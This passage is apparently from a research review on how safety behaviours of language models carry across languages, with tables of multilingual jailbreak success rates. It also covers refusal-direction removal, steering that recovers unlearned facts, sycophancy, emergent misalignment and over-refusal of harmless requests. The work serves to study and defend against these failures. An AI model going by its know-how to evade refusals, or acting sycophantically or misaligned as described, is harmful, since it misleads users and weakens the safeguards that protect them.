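Here Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, and σ turns any number into a probability. The constant β, 0.1 in these runs, scales the difference between the refusal's change and the harmful answer's change. At the start both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the refusal's log-probability rises by 5 and the harmful answer's falls by 5, the loss drops to 0.31.

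Krasnodębska and colleagues started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from which other developers had permanently removed the refusal direction. They trained each model on four mixtures of languages and measured attack success. The table gives averages in percent.

| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 8B, all | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource | 70B, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
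| None (refusal removed) | 59.8 | 59.0 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| All 12, balanced | 1.1 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the 70B model, English-only training was insufficient for some languages. Attack success fell to 0.05% in English but only to 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. Balanced training lowered the Slovak and Slovenian rates to 0.7% and 1.5% and gave the lowest average attack success of the four mixtures.

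Krasnodębska and colleagues say that balanced training was also best for the 8B model, but their figures show the opposite. Balanced training had the highest average of the four mixtures, and the mixture without English had the lowest. These differences are small, and the study reports only one run per mixture. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* repeated its training with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of attack success between runs was 0.3 points in one model and 1.1 in another.

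The balanced set also has 12 times as many examples as the English one, so the 70B model may have benefited from more training rather than more languages. A run with 2,889 examples spread over all 12 languages would separate the two effects.

English-only training was insufficient, but much of its effect transferred to other languages. In the six lower-resource languages, it eliminated 87% of the 70B model's harmful answers and 94% of the 8B model's. This would be hard to explain if each language had a fully separate refusal mechanism.

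Two features of the experiment probably make transfer look better than it is. First, RefusEU contains only requests that a model should refuse, so a model can score well by becoming less useful in general. On a small set of harmless tasks in the lower-resource languages, English-only training lowered the 8B model's correctness score from 2.05 to 1.14 (the minimum is 1) and the 70B model's from 4.15 to 3.48.

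Second, both models had previously been able to refuse, so English training may only have had to reconnect refusal to a harm signal that the languages already shared. The runs therefore measure how well refusal returns in other languages, and restoring it may be easier than spreading it when a model first learns to refuse.

### One language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each of the other 11 languages separately. Every run lowered attack success in all 12 languages, but transfer was asymmetric. Attack success in Latvian was 6.2% after training on English, but attack success in English was 35.0% after training on Latvian. The angle between the two refusal directions can't by itself explain this asymmetry.

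Latvian training even worked less well in Latvian (8.1%) than English training did. The same was true of seven of the 11 languages, including Polish, Spanish and Lithuanian. This is strong evidence against separate mechanisms, at least for relearned refusal. It also suggests that Latvian examples give a poorer training signal, perhaps because the model processes Latvian less well.

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese, but other pairs don't fit this pattern. Training on Italian left the attack success rate at 12.4% in Spanish, and training on Lithuanian left it at 13.8% in Latvian, its closest living relative. Training on French left it at only 1.4% in Slovenian.

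The language of the answers may explain more of the pattern. The next table shows the 8B model's average results across the six lower-resource languages for each high-resource training language.

| Language of training | Harmful answers | Answers in the language of the question |
|---|---|---|
| German | 7.7% | 13% |
| French | 3.5% | 16% |
| Spanish | 11.8% | 44% |
| English | 3.3% | 49% |
| Portuguese | 16.9% | 77% |
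| Italian | 14.5% | 83% |

Apart from English, the languages that transferred best were those in which training mostly stopped the model from answering in the language of the question. After French training, only 3.4% of its answers to Slovenian requests were in Slovenian. The model may have learned to answer harmful Slovenian requests with a stock refusal in a language in which it refuses more readily. In that case, it recognizes harm across languages but has not learned to refuse in Slovenian.

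This could also explain why English-only training seems to transfer better in the smaller model. The 70B model almost always answered in the language of the question, so its results show whether it can refuse in Slovenian itself.

### Pulling other languages toward English

Besides training selected neurons, researchers have tried to extend safe behavior to other languages by making the model process them more like English. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, first trained Qwen2.5 7B with DPO on English alone. The share of safe answers, averaged over ten languages, rose from 59.6% to 66.4%, but in Swahili it rose only from 6.1% to 7.2%.

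They then added a second term to the loss. For each English training prompt, the model also reads translations into the other nine languages. The method takes the final layer's vector at the last token of each version, applies a learned linear projection and scales the result to length 1. It stacks these vectors as the columns of a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values k₁, k₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. If all the vectors are parallel, only k₁ is above zero. The added term is

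−log[exp(k₁/τ) / Σ exp(kⱼ/τ)]

where τ controls how sharply the term favors k₁. With two languages whose vectors have cosine c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). They are both 1 when the vectors are perpendicular, 1.34 and 0.45 at a cosine of 0.8, and 1.41 and 0 when the vectors are parallel. Lowering the loss therefore pulls the translations of a prompt together. The method needs translated prompts but no answers in the other languages.

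With this term, the average share of safe answers rose to 95.9%, and the share in Swahili rose to 92.8%. For Gemma 2 9B, the share of safe answers in Kurdish was 18.9% before training, 16.6% after English-only DPO and 95.0% with the added term. The method also helped in five languages not used in the training prompts, including Korean and Javanese. In these languages, the average success rate of attacks on Qwen was 8.1% before training, 3.6% after English-only DPO and 0.5% with the added term.

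The Swahili baseline probably exaggerates the improvement. By the first measure, about 94% of the original Qwen's Swahili answers were not safe, yet only 30.8% of Swahili attacks succeeded on MultiJail. The gap was even wider when Bu and colleagues trained Qwen with the method from *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to carry the difference in reward between safe and unsafe answers over from English to other languages. By the first measure, 95.6% of the retrained model's Swahili answers were not safe, yet only 0.3% of Swahili attacks succeeded on MultiJail. The two measures use different prompts and may also count garbled answers, which are neither safe nor harmful, differently.

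The method's success doesn't show that the languages already shared a refusal mechanism. Making the Swahili vector match the English one at the last token of the prompt, where the coming refusal is already detectable, is close to training refusal in Swahili directly. Bu and colleagues found that the method worked better in deeper layers, with the highest safety rates near the output. But applying it in the final layer lowered Qwen's average on a multilingual exam from 55.2% to 52.7%.

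### Editing weights to copy the English pattern

Liang and colleagues skip gradient training and calculate a change to the weights in a single step. They edit only the weights W that feed the model's safety neurons, and choose a change ΔW that makes harmful requests in other languages activate these neurons as English ones do. The calculation minimizes

‖XΔW − D‖² + γ‖HΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

The rows of X are the inputs to the layer for harmful requests in the other languages. D is the gap between the English activation pattern and the pattern these requests currently produce. H contains the inputs for harmless requests, so the second term penalizes changes to ordinary behavior. The third term keeps the edit small, and a limit on the rank of ΔW restricts the edit to a few independent directions.

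This edit comes closer than DPO to testing the weaker-drive hypothesis. If the model answers unsafe Bengali requests only because they activate the English safety neurons too weakly, giving them the English pattern should restore refusal. In Llama 3.2 3B, the edit reduced unsafe answers in Bengali from 110 to 65 out of 313 but increased them in Hebrew from 39 to 46. English had six before the edit. The repair was partial at best, but the edit may not have reproduced the English pattern closely because it uses a low-rank linear approximation.

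The edit also seems to do more than copy the model's English behavior to other languages. In Qwen2.5 3B, it reduced unsafe answers in English itself from 61 to 14, which could result from a general shift toward refusal. Scores on math problems and exam questions stayed fairly stable, but these tests don't measure whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

### When training on safe answers makes refusal worse

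Fine-tuning in one language can also weaken refusal in others, even when the training is meant to improve safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 risky prompts in ten languages and trained three smaller models to imitate them. On MultiJail, attack success rose from 5.0% to 21.6% in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% in Qwen3 8B. It also rose from 12.5% to 13.9% in Llama 3 8B, a change small enough to be due to chance.

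The researchers suspect the damage came from the roughly one third of o1-mini's answers that discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of simply refusing. Removing these answers reduced or reversed the damage, although the models still lost some math ability.

The damage probably reached languages outside the training data. The study averages results over groups of three languages, and only one language in each group appeared in training. The success rate of attacks on Gemma rose by 14 to 19 points in every group. If the untrained languages had been unaffected, the rate would have had to rise by 42 to 56 points in each trained language (Chinese, Arabic and Bengali).

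### Separate mechanisms or weak input

If refusal training in English transfers only partly to another language, the model could have a separate refusal mechanism for that language that the training didn't change, or requests in that language could activate a shared mechanism too weakly.

The best evidence for weak input comes from *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained models in English, Chinese and Korean and tested them in ten languages. Six existing training methods reduced attack success in Thai on Llama 3.1 8B from 17% to between 0% and 3%, without any training in Thai. On Qwen2.5 7B, attack success in Swahili started at 56% and ended between 44% and 57%.

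Yang and colleagues then looked for a harm signal that these methods had not used. They chose the middle layer where translations of a request cluster most clearly relative to texts in the same language. They trained a small classifier on this layer's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, again using only English, Chinese and Korean. They then trained the model to use the classifier's output when answering. The attack success rate in Swahili fell to 13%.

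Qwen's middle layers therefore contained usable information about harm in Swahili, in a form close enough to the English one for the classifier to transfer. The classifier also became more accurate in Swahili as the Qwen2.5 models' Swahili exam scores rose, as expected if a shared refusal mechanism was receiving too weak a signal in Swahili. But the method builds a new connection from the middle layers to the answer, so the results don't show that this was happening. Attack success in Swahili was still 25% on a second test set.

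Transfer also depends on the model. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), training only on high-resource languages left attack success on the multilingual AdvBench-x set at 1.2% for Gemma 2 9B and 5.9% for Qwen3 8B, though Qwen3 8B's rate on MultiJail was 23.4%. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports gains in Swahili and Javanese, although training covered only four of the ten test languages and included neither of these.

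A third explanation is that the model learned to refuse only when the text is in English. Measuring the harm and refusal directions before and after English-only training could distinguish all three explanations. Ideally, the experiment would start from a model that has never learned to refuse, so its refusal direction would have to be computed after training. The table gives each explanation's predictions for a language, such as Slovenian, where transfer is incomplete.

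| Explanation | Harmful Slovenian requests along the English harm direction | The same requests along the new English refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak input to a shared mechanism | Clearly above harmless ones, but less far than in English | Above harmless ones, but often below the threshold |
| Refusal tied to English text | About as far as in English | Little or no movement |
| Separate mechanism | Little separation, although a Slovenian classifier finds one | Little or no movement |

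Removing the new refusal direction would be a further check. If the model then stops refusing the Slovenian requests it had refused after training, those refusals depended on what it learned in English.

The training studies come close to making this measurement. Bu and colleagues compared the trained models' internal representations of translated prompts, and found that English-only DPO left the differences between languages about as large as before. But two prompts can have very different representations overall and still be equally far along a harm direction. Yang and colleagues measured harm directly, but trained their classifier before the safety training. Repeating Oppong and colleagues' comparison of directions, once before English training and once after, would provide much of the missing evidence, provided the harmless prompts came from the same source in every language.

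### What a developer can claim about untrained languages

A developer who has trained and tested refusal only in English can't claim that the model refuses in other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models on 200 harmful English requests and their translations into 59 other languages. Olmo 3.1 32B gave no harmful answers to the English requests, but 13.7% of its answers to the translations were harmful. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers to 13.0% of the English requests and 5.3% of the translations. A developer therefore can't infer from English results alone whether a model will give harmful answers more or less often in other languages.

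Neuwinger and colleagues trained several models on data in 44 languages and report that the models improved nearly as much in untrained languages as in trained ones. This is encouraging for developers who train on dozens of languages, but it is weaker evidence about training on one. Averages can also hide a serious failure in a single language. After English-only training, Krasnodębska and colleagues' 70B model gave harmful answers to an average of 5.6% of requests in the 11 untrained languages, but to 19.8% in Slovenian.

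Studies that claim to have trained a model to refuse should also report how often it refuses harmless requests. Training Llama 3.1 8B on Neuwinger and colleagues' data lowered attack success from 15.9% to 2.0%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%. In Olmo 3 7B, attack success fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

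Translated prompts miss some failures, even in a language that a developer has tested. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic terms in their prompts with local groups, institutions and events, and kept the rest of the wording fixed. The two versions produced harmful answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviors they exposed were common to both.

If a developer has neither trained nor tested refusal in a language, any claim about how well the model refuses in that language is a prediction based on other languages. The prediction is most credible when the model refuses well in other languages without refusal training that it processes about equally well. A small test is better evidence than a prediction. If the model refuses all of 60 representative harmful requests in the new language, its true failure rate on such requests is probably below 5%.

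## Toxicity, truthfulness and other behaviors besides refusal

To refuse, a model has to recognize that a request is harmful and respond in a way it learned from training examples. Other safety behaviors rely on recognition and learned responses to different degrees. Judging whether a claim is true is mostly recognition, while deflecting a question about Tiananmen Square is a learned response to an easily recognized topic. Since a model's middle layers represent meaning in largely the same way across languages, we might expect recognition to carry over between languages and learned responses to depend more on the languages of the training data.

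### Toxic text

By 2024, several studies had found that English safety training often fails to stop models from answering harmful requests in other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found that English training transferred much better when the goal was to keep a model from continuing a text with insults, threats or obscenities. They trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They tested the models in 17 languages on about 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, sampling 25 continuations per prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

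| Model | Before training | After English-only training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained under 2% of their parameters but all of those in the two smallest models. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

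The contrast with refusal is smaller than it was in 2024. Krasnodębska and colleagues' English-only refusal training eliminated 87% to 94% of harmful answers in six lower-resource languages, about the same as the 92% reduction in toxicity in mGPT. But their models had been able to refuse before, whereas mGPT had no earlier safety training to restore. The toxicity result is therefore better evidence that behavior a model first learns in English can spread to other languages.

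To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues examined mGPT's feed-forward neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when active. They trained a probe to recognize toxic English comments and picked the 100 neurons whose vectors aligned most closely with the probe's direction. They then kept the 36 that were active while the model continued toxic English prompts. Some of the 36 vectors raise the probability of related words in many languages at once, such as sexual terms in English, Spanish and Russian. Before training, the 36 neurons were active on toxic prompts in many of the 17 languages, and English-only training lowered their activity in all of them.

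Directly lowering the activity of these 36 of 196,608 neurons cut average toxicity across the languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers subtracted a fixed amount from each neuron's activity, which can push it below zero and counteract toxicity from other neurons, much as steering can. The result therefore doesn't prove that the 36 neurons produce most of the toxic text in Korean. Setting their activity to zero would be closer to an ablation.

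Transfer was greatest in languages that mGPT represents similarly to English. For 200 toxic prompts in each language, Li and colleagues checked how often the English prompt with the most similar internal representation was the correct translation. This retrieval accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity, so it accounts for about half the variation between languages. However, Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, where toxicity fell least, also have the least text in mGPT's training data, which could explain both their weaker alignment with English and the weaker transfer.

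### Truth

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters whether 1,500 claims were true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. It scored each claim by how strongly the model favored "true" over "false", and used the AUC to measure how well the scores separated true claims from false ones. On average, the AUC was 0.046 higher in English than in the other languages. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it was 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

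A linear probe on the same model's activations separated true from false Arabic claims with an AUC of 0.871. The model therefore encoded whether the claims were true but did not use this information in its answers. This resembles Aziz and colleagues' finding that models can separate harmful from harmless requests in languages where they rarely refuse. Ahmad and colleagues attribute 0.026 of the average gap to weaker encoding of truth outside English and 0.021 to a failure to use the encoded information.

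To repair the second part, they transformed each activation x in language L by

x' = (x − m_L)R + m_English

where m_L and m_English are average activations for claims in the two languages and R is a rotation. They computed R from 750 translated claims, without using the information about which were true. In their toy example, the model's answer depends only on the first coordinate. English true claims lie at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the first coordinate separates them. In Arabic, the true claims lie at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and the false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3). The second coordinate now separates them perfectly, but the first is useless. Subtracting the Arabic average of (5, 5) and rotating by 90° moves every claim to its English position.

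The correction, applied at up to three layers, closed 75% of the gap on average and raised the small Llama model's AUC in Arabic to 0.841. The shift alone achieved 43% of the gain and the rotation alone 74%. A general linear map, which can stretch and compress the activations as well as rotate them, gave worse results than no correction.

The rotation's success suggests that truth lies along somewhat different directions in different languages. It doesn't show how large the angle between them is, because the rotation also realigns topics, names and everything else in the claims. Ahmad and colleagues could measure that angle by computing a truth direction in each language and comparing the directions before and after the rotation.

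Signals of false answers also carry over between languages, though less well. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained classifiers to detect six models' wrong answers to 772 questions in English and Arabic. The classifiers used token probabilities and measures of how much the model's internal state changes from layer to layer. Transfer between the languages worked for most models but was always weaker than detection within one language. These measures describe the size of the changes more than their direction, so a classifier could transfer between two languages even if their truth directions were perpendicular.

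Output tests alone can make the languages look more equal than this. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) compared the answers of 12 models in English, Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish and found that truthfulness differed less between languages than expected.

### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six models on 33 opinion topics in 38 languages. For each prompt, they compared the average log-probability per token of two fixed replies, one agreeing with the user and one declining or disagreeing. In high-resource languages, the agreeing reply had the higher average for 21% to 37% of prompts, depending on the model. In five languages that are nearly absent from instruction-tuning data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, the range was 35% to 57%.

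Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training fails to reach these languages. But a model that couldn't read Khmer at all would prefer each of the two replies about half the time if they were equally predictable as text. Most of the rise could therefore come from lost comprehension rather than a stronger tendency to agree. This would also explain why the gap was about the same on neutral topics as on dangerous ones (18.2 and 19.8 points in Qwen2.5 7B). Lost comprehension can't easily explain the rates above 70% that some models reached on dangerous topics in these languages.

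Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, separated the two causes. They first asked factual questions without pressure, then challenged the answers with messages such as "Most people disagree with that answer." On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English but only 10% in Japanese. GPT-5.4 mini abandoned between 16% and 26% in each of the six languages tested. All six languages are high-resource, and Qwen answered most accurately in English, so neither the amount of training text nor the model's competence explains Qwen's pattern.

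*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) proposes counting the prompts on which a model agrees in exactly one of six languages. These cases could come from separate tendencies to agree in each language or from a shared tendency close to its threshold. All three studies measure only outputs, so they can't show whether languages share a sycophancy direction.

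### The assistant persona

Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant, but some prompts get harmful answers by having the model play another role. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) looked for the direction that separates the assistant role from other roles in Qwen3 32B's activations, across 31 languages. For each language, they averaged the activations over the model's ordinary answers and subtracted the average over answers in which it fully played one of 30 roles.

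The persona direction's cosine with its English counterpart ranged from 0.378 in Swahili to 0.911 in Spanish and averaged 0.743. Noise explains little of the gap between Swahili and English. Two independent English runs had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and two Swahili runs had 0.886, so if the two languages shared the same direction, their measured cosine would be about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93. The difference vectors were also shorter in languages with less text on the web. The persona therefore seems to have a language-specific part and a weaker signal in those languages, although nobody checked the machine translations by hand.

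Yoo and colleagues then steered the model along these directions while it answered harmful requests framed as role-play in nine languages. Without steering, it gave clear help with 51.1% of them. Steering toward the assistant lowered this to 22.9% at the highest strength, and steering away from it raised it to 57.7%. Steering away with the language's own direction raised the rate by an average of 2.1 points more than steering away with the English one. This difference is small compared with the 28-point drop, but it is about a third of the 6.6-point rise. Strong steering toward the assistant worked about as well with the English direction as with the language's own, as expected if a large enough push along a partly shared direction is sufficient.

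A safeguard that depends on a fixed threshold transfers less well. One existing method raises activations to a minimum level along the English assistant direction. Ordinary English answers are above that minimum on average and stay unchanged, but ordinary answers in all 30 other languages are below it, so the method would alter them too. Yoo and colleagues take this to mean that the model is closer to role-playing in those languages. The gap could also come from a general offset between languages, since average activations differ by language at every layer.

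Chinese is an exception to the link with resources. Its cosine with English is only 0.62, but its difference vector is the longest of all. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model's Chinese persona includes a rule-following component, perhaps related to how Qwen models handle political questions in Chinese.

### Political questions in Chinese and English

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked open models about topics that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. GLM-4, GLM-Z1, DeepSeek-R1 7B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini each refused none of the 32 English questions but two or three of the 16 Chinese ones. Qwen3 8B refused four questions in each language, which is 12.5% of the English set and 25% of the Chinese set. However, the English questions use four levels of wording, while the Chinese questions use only the two harshest. If all four of Qwen's English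 refusals were at those two levels, its refusal rates at those levels would be the same in both languages.

Most of the control over political answers comes from behaviors other than refusal, such as party framing and deflection. Human reviewers found party framing in 94% of Qwen2.5 7B's Chinese answers and 78% of DeepSeek's. GLM-4's Chinese answers were 88% accurate and had no such framing. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models deflect, for example by pointing the user to official channels, in 23% of their political answers in Chinese but only 2% in English. When they fail to comply in English, they usually refuse outright. A refusal direction chosen by the probability of words like "Sorry" could entirely miss deflection in Chinese.

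These differences don't always follow the developer's home language. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused many questions about political figures in Russian, but the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic. Some of those refusals were statements that the model did not know the person.

Frank also trained linear probes on the models' internal activations. The probes separated politically sensitive prompts from matched controls perfectly, but they did the same with randomly shuffled labels, because 48 prompts are too few to test a probe in a space of thousands of dimensions. In a better test, Frank trained the probes on five topics and applied them to a sixth, and probes at the best layers were 94% to 100% accurate. Removing the political direction then ended refusals in the four models tested. Three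 of them mostly gave accurate or partly accurate answers afterwards, while Qwen3 8B often substituted the wrong historical event.

Frank concludes that the language of the question changes the model's response but not whether it recognizes the topic. This is plausible, since GLM-Z1 answers in English the same questions it refuses in Chinese. But Frank ran the probes on a separate set of prompts, not the Chinese ones, and so did not measure recognition in both languages. Removing the English political direction while the model reads Chinese questions would show whether the Chinese responses depend on that direction.

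### Misalignment from narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* tested whether this effect spreads between languages. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English text, then tested it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

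Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, though unevenly. The researchers found signs of a shared misalignment direction, and misalignment spread most to the languages whose internal representations overlap most with that direction. This resembles the link between retrieval accuracy and transfer in mGPT. The overlap is internal evidence of sharing, but its correlation with the spread of misalignment doesn't establish that the direction causes the bad behavior in Yoruba. Ablating the direction in Yoruba could test that.

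### Recognition, response and training data

Models' ability to recognize toxicity and truth carries over between languages, but imperfectly. The neurons that promote toxic text in English also respond to toxic prompts in many other languages, and models encode whether a claim is true even in languages where they answer badly. However, the representation of truth seems to need a different rotation for each language before the model can use it. Models can therefore recognize the same property across languages without necessarily representing it along the same direction.

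Learned responses vary more in how widely languages share them. A single model can give different political answers in Chinese and English, while misalignment learned in English spreads to Yoruba. Refusal is also learned, and removing one language's refusal direction ends refusal in other well-protected languages. So whether a behavior is learned doesn't predict how widely languages share it.

The training data may better predict whether a behavior carries over between languages. English refusal examples don't train a model to answer the same request in Chinese. But Chinese and English texts about Tiananmen Square often differ in content, so training on both can teach a model to answer differently in each language. A developer could test this explanation with questions about an invented politician, training one copy of a model only on English deflections and another on the same deflections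 plus factual answers in Chinese. If the explanation is right, only the first copy should deflect in Chinese.

Evidence that languages share refusal is also weak evidence about political answers, because the two behaviors can use different directions within one language. In four of the five models that Frank compared, the political direction and the direction for refusing harmful requests were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most about 0.07 when computed from enough prompts. In one of those models, Yi-1.5 9B, an earlier estimate from eight pairs of safety prompts gave a cosine of 0.83, which fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs.

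## Testing whether something removed in one language is gone in all

Developers sometimes claim to have removed a behavior or a piece of knowledge from a model. The best-tested claims come from machine unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. Unlearning is useful partly because European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and retraining a large model from scratch for each request would cost too much.

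In most unlearning experiments, researchers first fine-tune a model on questions and answers about invented people, whom it cannot have read about before. They then pick a few of these people as the forget set and train the model to stop answering questions about them while still answering questions about the others. One method, gradient ascent, lowers the probability of the correct answer. Preference methods such as DPO can instead reward a reply like "I don't know". Finally, the researchers ask the questions again, both in the language used for unlearning and in others.

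### Losing a fact and losing a disposition

It is easier to test whether a model has lost a fact than whether it has lost a disposition such as refusal. If steering makes a model name an invented author's birthplace, and the steering vector contains nothing about that author, the answer must still have been in the model's weights. But steering can also make a model refuse harmless requests that it would have answered even before it was edited, so a refusal under steering doesn't show that the original refusal mechanism survived the edit.

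Tests for removed facts also have a clear baseline, a model trained on everything except the forget set. For refusal, the closest equivalent is a model that never had safety training. A researcher could train both that model and the edited one to refuse. If the edited one learns faster, some of the old mechanism probably remains.

The two cases overlap, however. Training a model to say "I don't know" about certain people gives it a new disposition but may not remove its knowledge of them.

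### How far forgetting spreads

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU, an English set of 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. German shares a language family and a script with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. The researchers used DPO to make Qwen2.5 7B forget two of the invented authors, and repeated this with five different forget sets. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 on whether they had the same meaning as the correct answers. Its judgments matched human annotators' 89% of the time.

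The clearest results come from a version of Qwen that had learned the facts in all five languages and scored 92 to 100 in each. The table shows how many points it lost on the authors it was made to forget.

| Language of unlearning | English questions | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88 | 45 | 49 | 19 | 8 |
| German | 39 | 84 | 28 | 21 | 8 |
| Turkish | 32 | 30 | 87 | 11 | 5 |
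| Russian | 13 | 13 | 11 | 85 | 7 |
| Chinese | 11 | 13 | 13 | 18 | 90 |

Unlearning worked well in the language where it was applied, but the model kept roughly half or more of its score in every other language. Xiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting spreads further between languages that share a family or a script, and further from languages with a lot of pretraining text, such as English and Chinese. The evidence is strongest for script. Forgetting spread much more between English and Turkish, which are unrelated but share a script, than between English and Russian, which are related but use different scripts. The effect of relatedness is less certain. Unlearning in English lowered the score by 19 points in Russian and 8 in Chinese, but the margins of error were 10 and 5 points, so the two ranges overlap.

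Dominance in pretraining could explain the English result but not the Chinese one. Unlearning in Chinese lowered scores in the other languages by 14 points on average, compared with 24 for unlearning in German and 20 for Turkish.

Forgetting can even spread from a language in which the model barely knows the answers. A version that had learned the facts only in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish and 11 in English, but unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. The English questions apparently activated what the model had learned in Turkish, even though it could barely answer them in English. In another test, a model that had learned the facts in English scored 11 on German questions, but 61 points higher when told to answer in English. A wrong answer in one language is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

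Unlearning in several languages at once had a larger effect than the separate results suggest. In the five-language version, unlearning in English, German or Turkish alone lowered the Chinese score by 5 to 8 points, while unlearning in all three together lowered it by 58. If each language combines a shared part with a part of its own, suppressing the answers in three languages may push training to change the shared part. But the joint run also had three times as many examples to forget, which could explain some of the difference. After the joint run, the model still scored about 42 in Chinese.

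### Suppression or erasure

To see where unlearning acts, Xiang and colleagues compared Qwen's activations on the same questions before and after unlearning. In most languages, the two sets of activations pointed in nearly the same direction through about two thirds of the layers and diverged only in the later ones. In Chinese, they also shifted noticeably in the middle layers. Cosine similarity is a crude measure here, because it was high even between unrelated questions. Still, if unlearning had simply reversed the learning, the activations would have returned to where they were before the model learned about the authors, and they didn't.

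To test whether the knowledge was recoverable, they computed a direction that captures the change unlearning makes. They used English questions about other authors and a separate copy of the model that had unlearned those authors. Steering against this direction restored about half of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma 2 9B. It restored some knowledge in all five languages, and a direction computed from Chinese questions gave similar results. Random directions of the same size restored much less.

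A single direction computed from questions about other people can't contain the answers to 40 questions about the forgotten authors, so the recovered answers must have stayed in the weights. Unlearning had suppressed them without erasing them. Recovery also worked in Gemma after unlearning with gradient ascent and with negative preference optimization (NPO), so the result doesn't depend on training the model to say "I don't know".

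The recovery figures are upper bounds, because Xiang and colleagues tuned the steering on the forgotten questions themselves. An attacker would also need access to the model's internal activations. The half that Qwen did not recover may be gone, or a single direction may not be enough to restore it. The model had learned these facts in a short fine-tuning run, and facts from pretraining may respond differently to unlearning.

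One direction reverses forgetting in every language, even though forgetting spreads unevenly across languages. This may be because the languages share a mechanism for withholding answers, but unlearning in English teaches the model to activate it mainly for questions in English and other languages with the same script. Such a mechanism would resemble a refusal direction that all languages share but that harmful requests activate more strongly in some than in others.

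### Removing the shared part or one language's part

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters. They had the models forget 10% of the authors in the dataset. They measured forgetting by the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts. A value above 0.1 counts as success, because it means the test found no clear difference between the two models.

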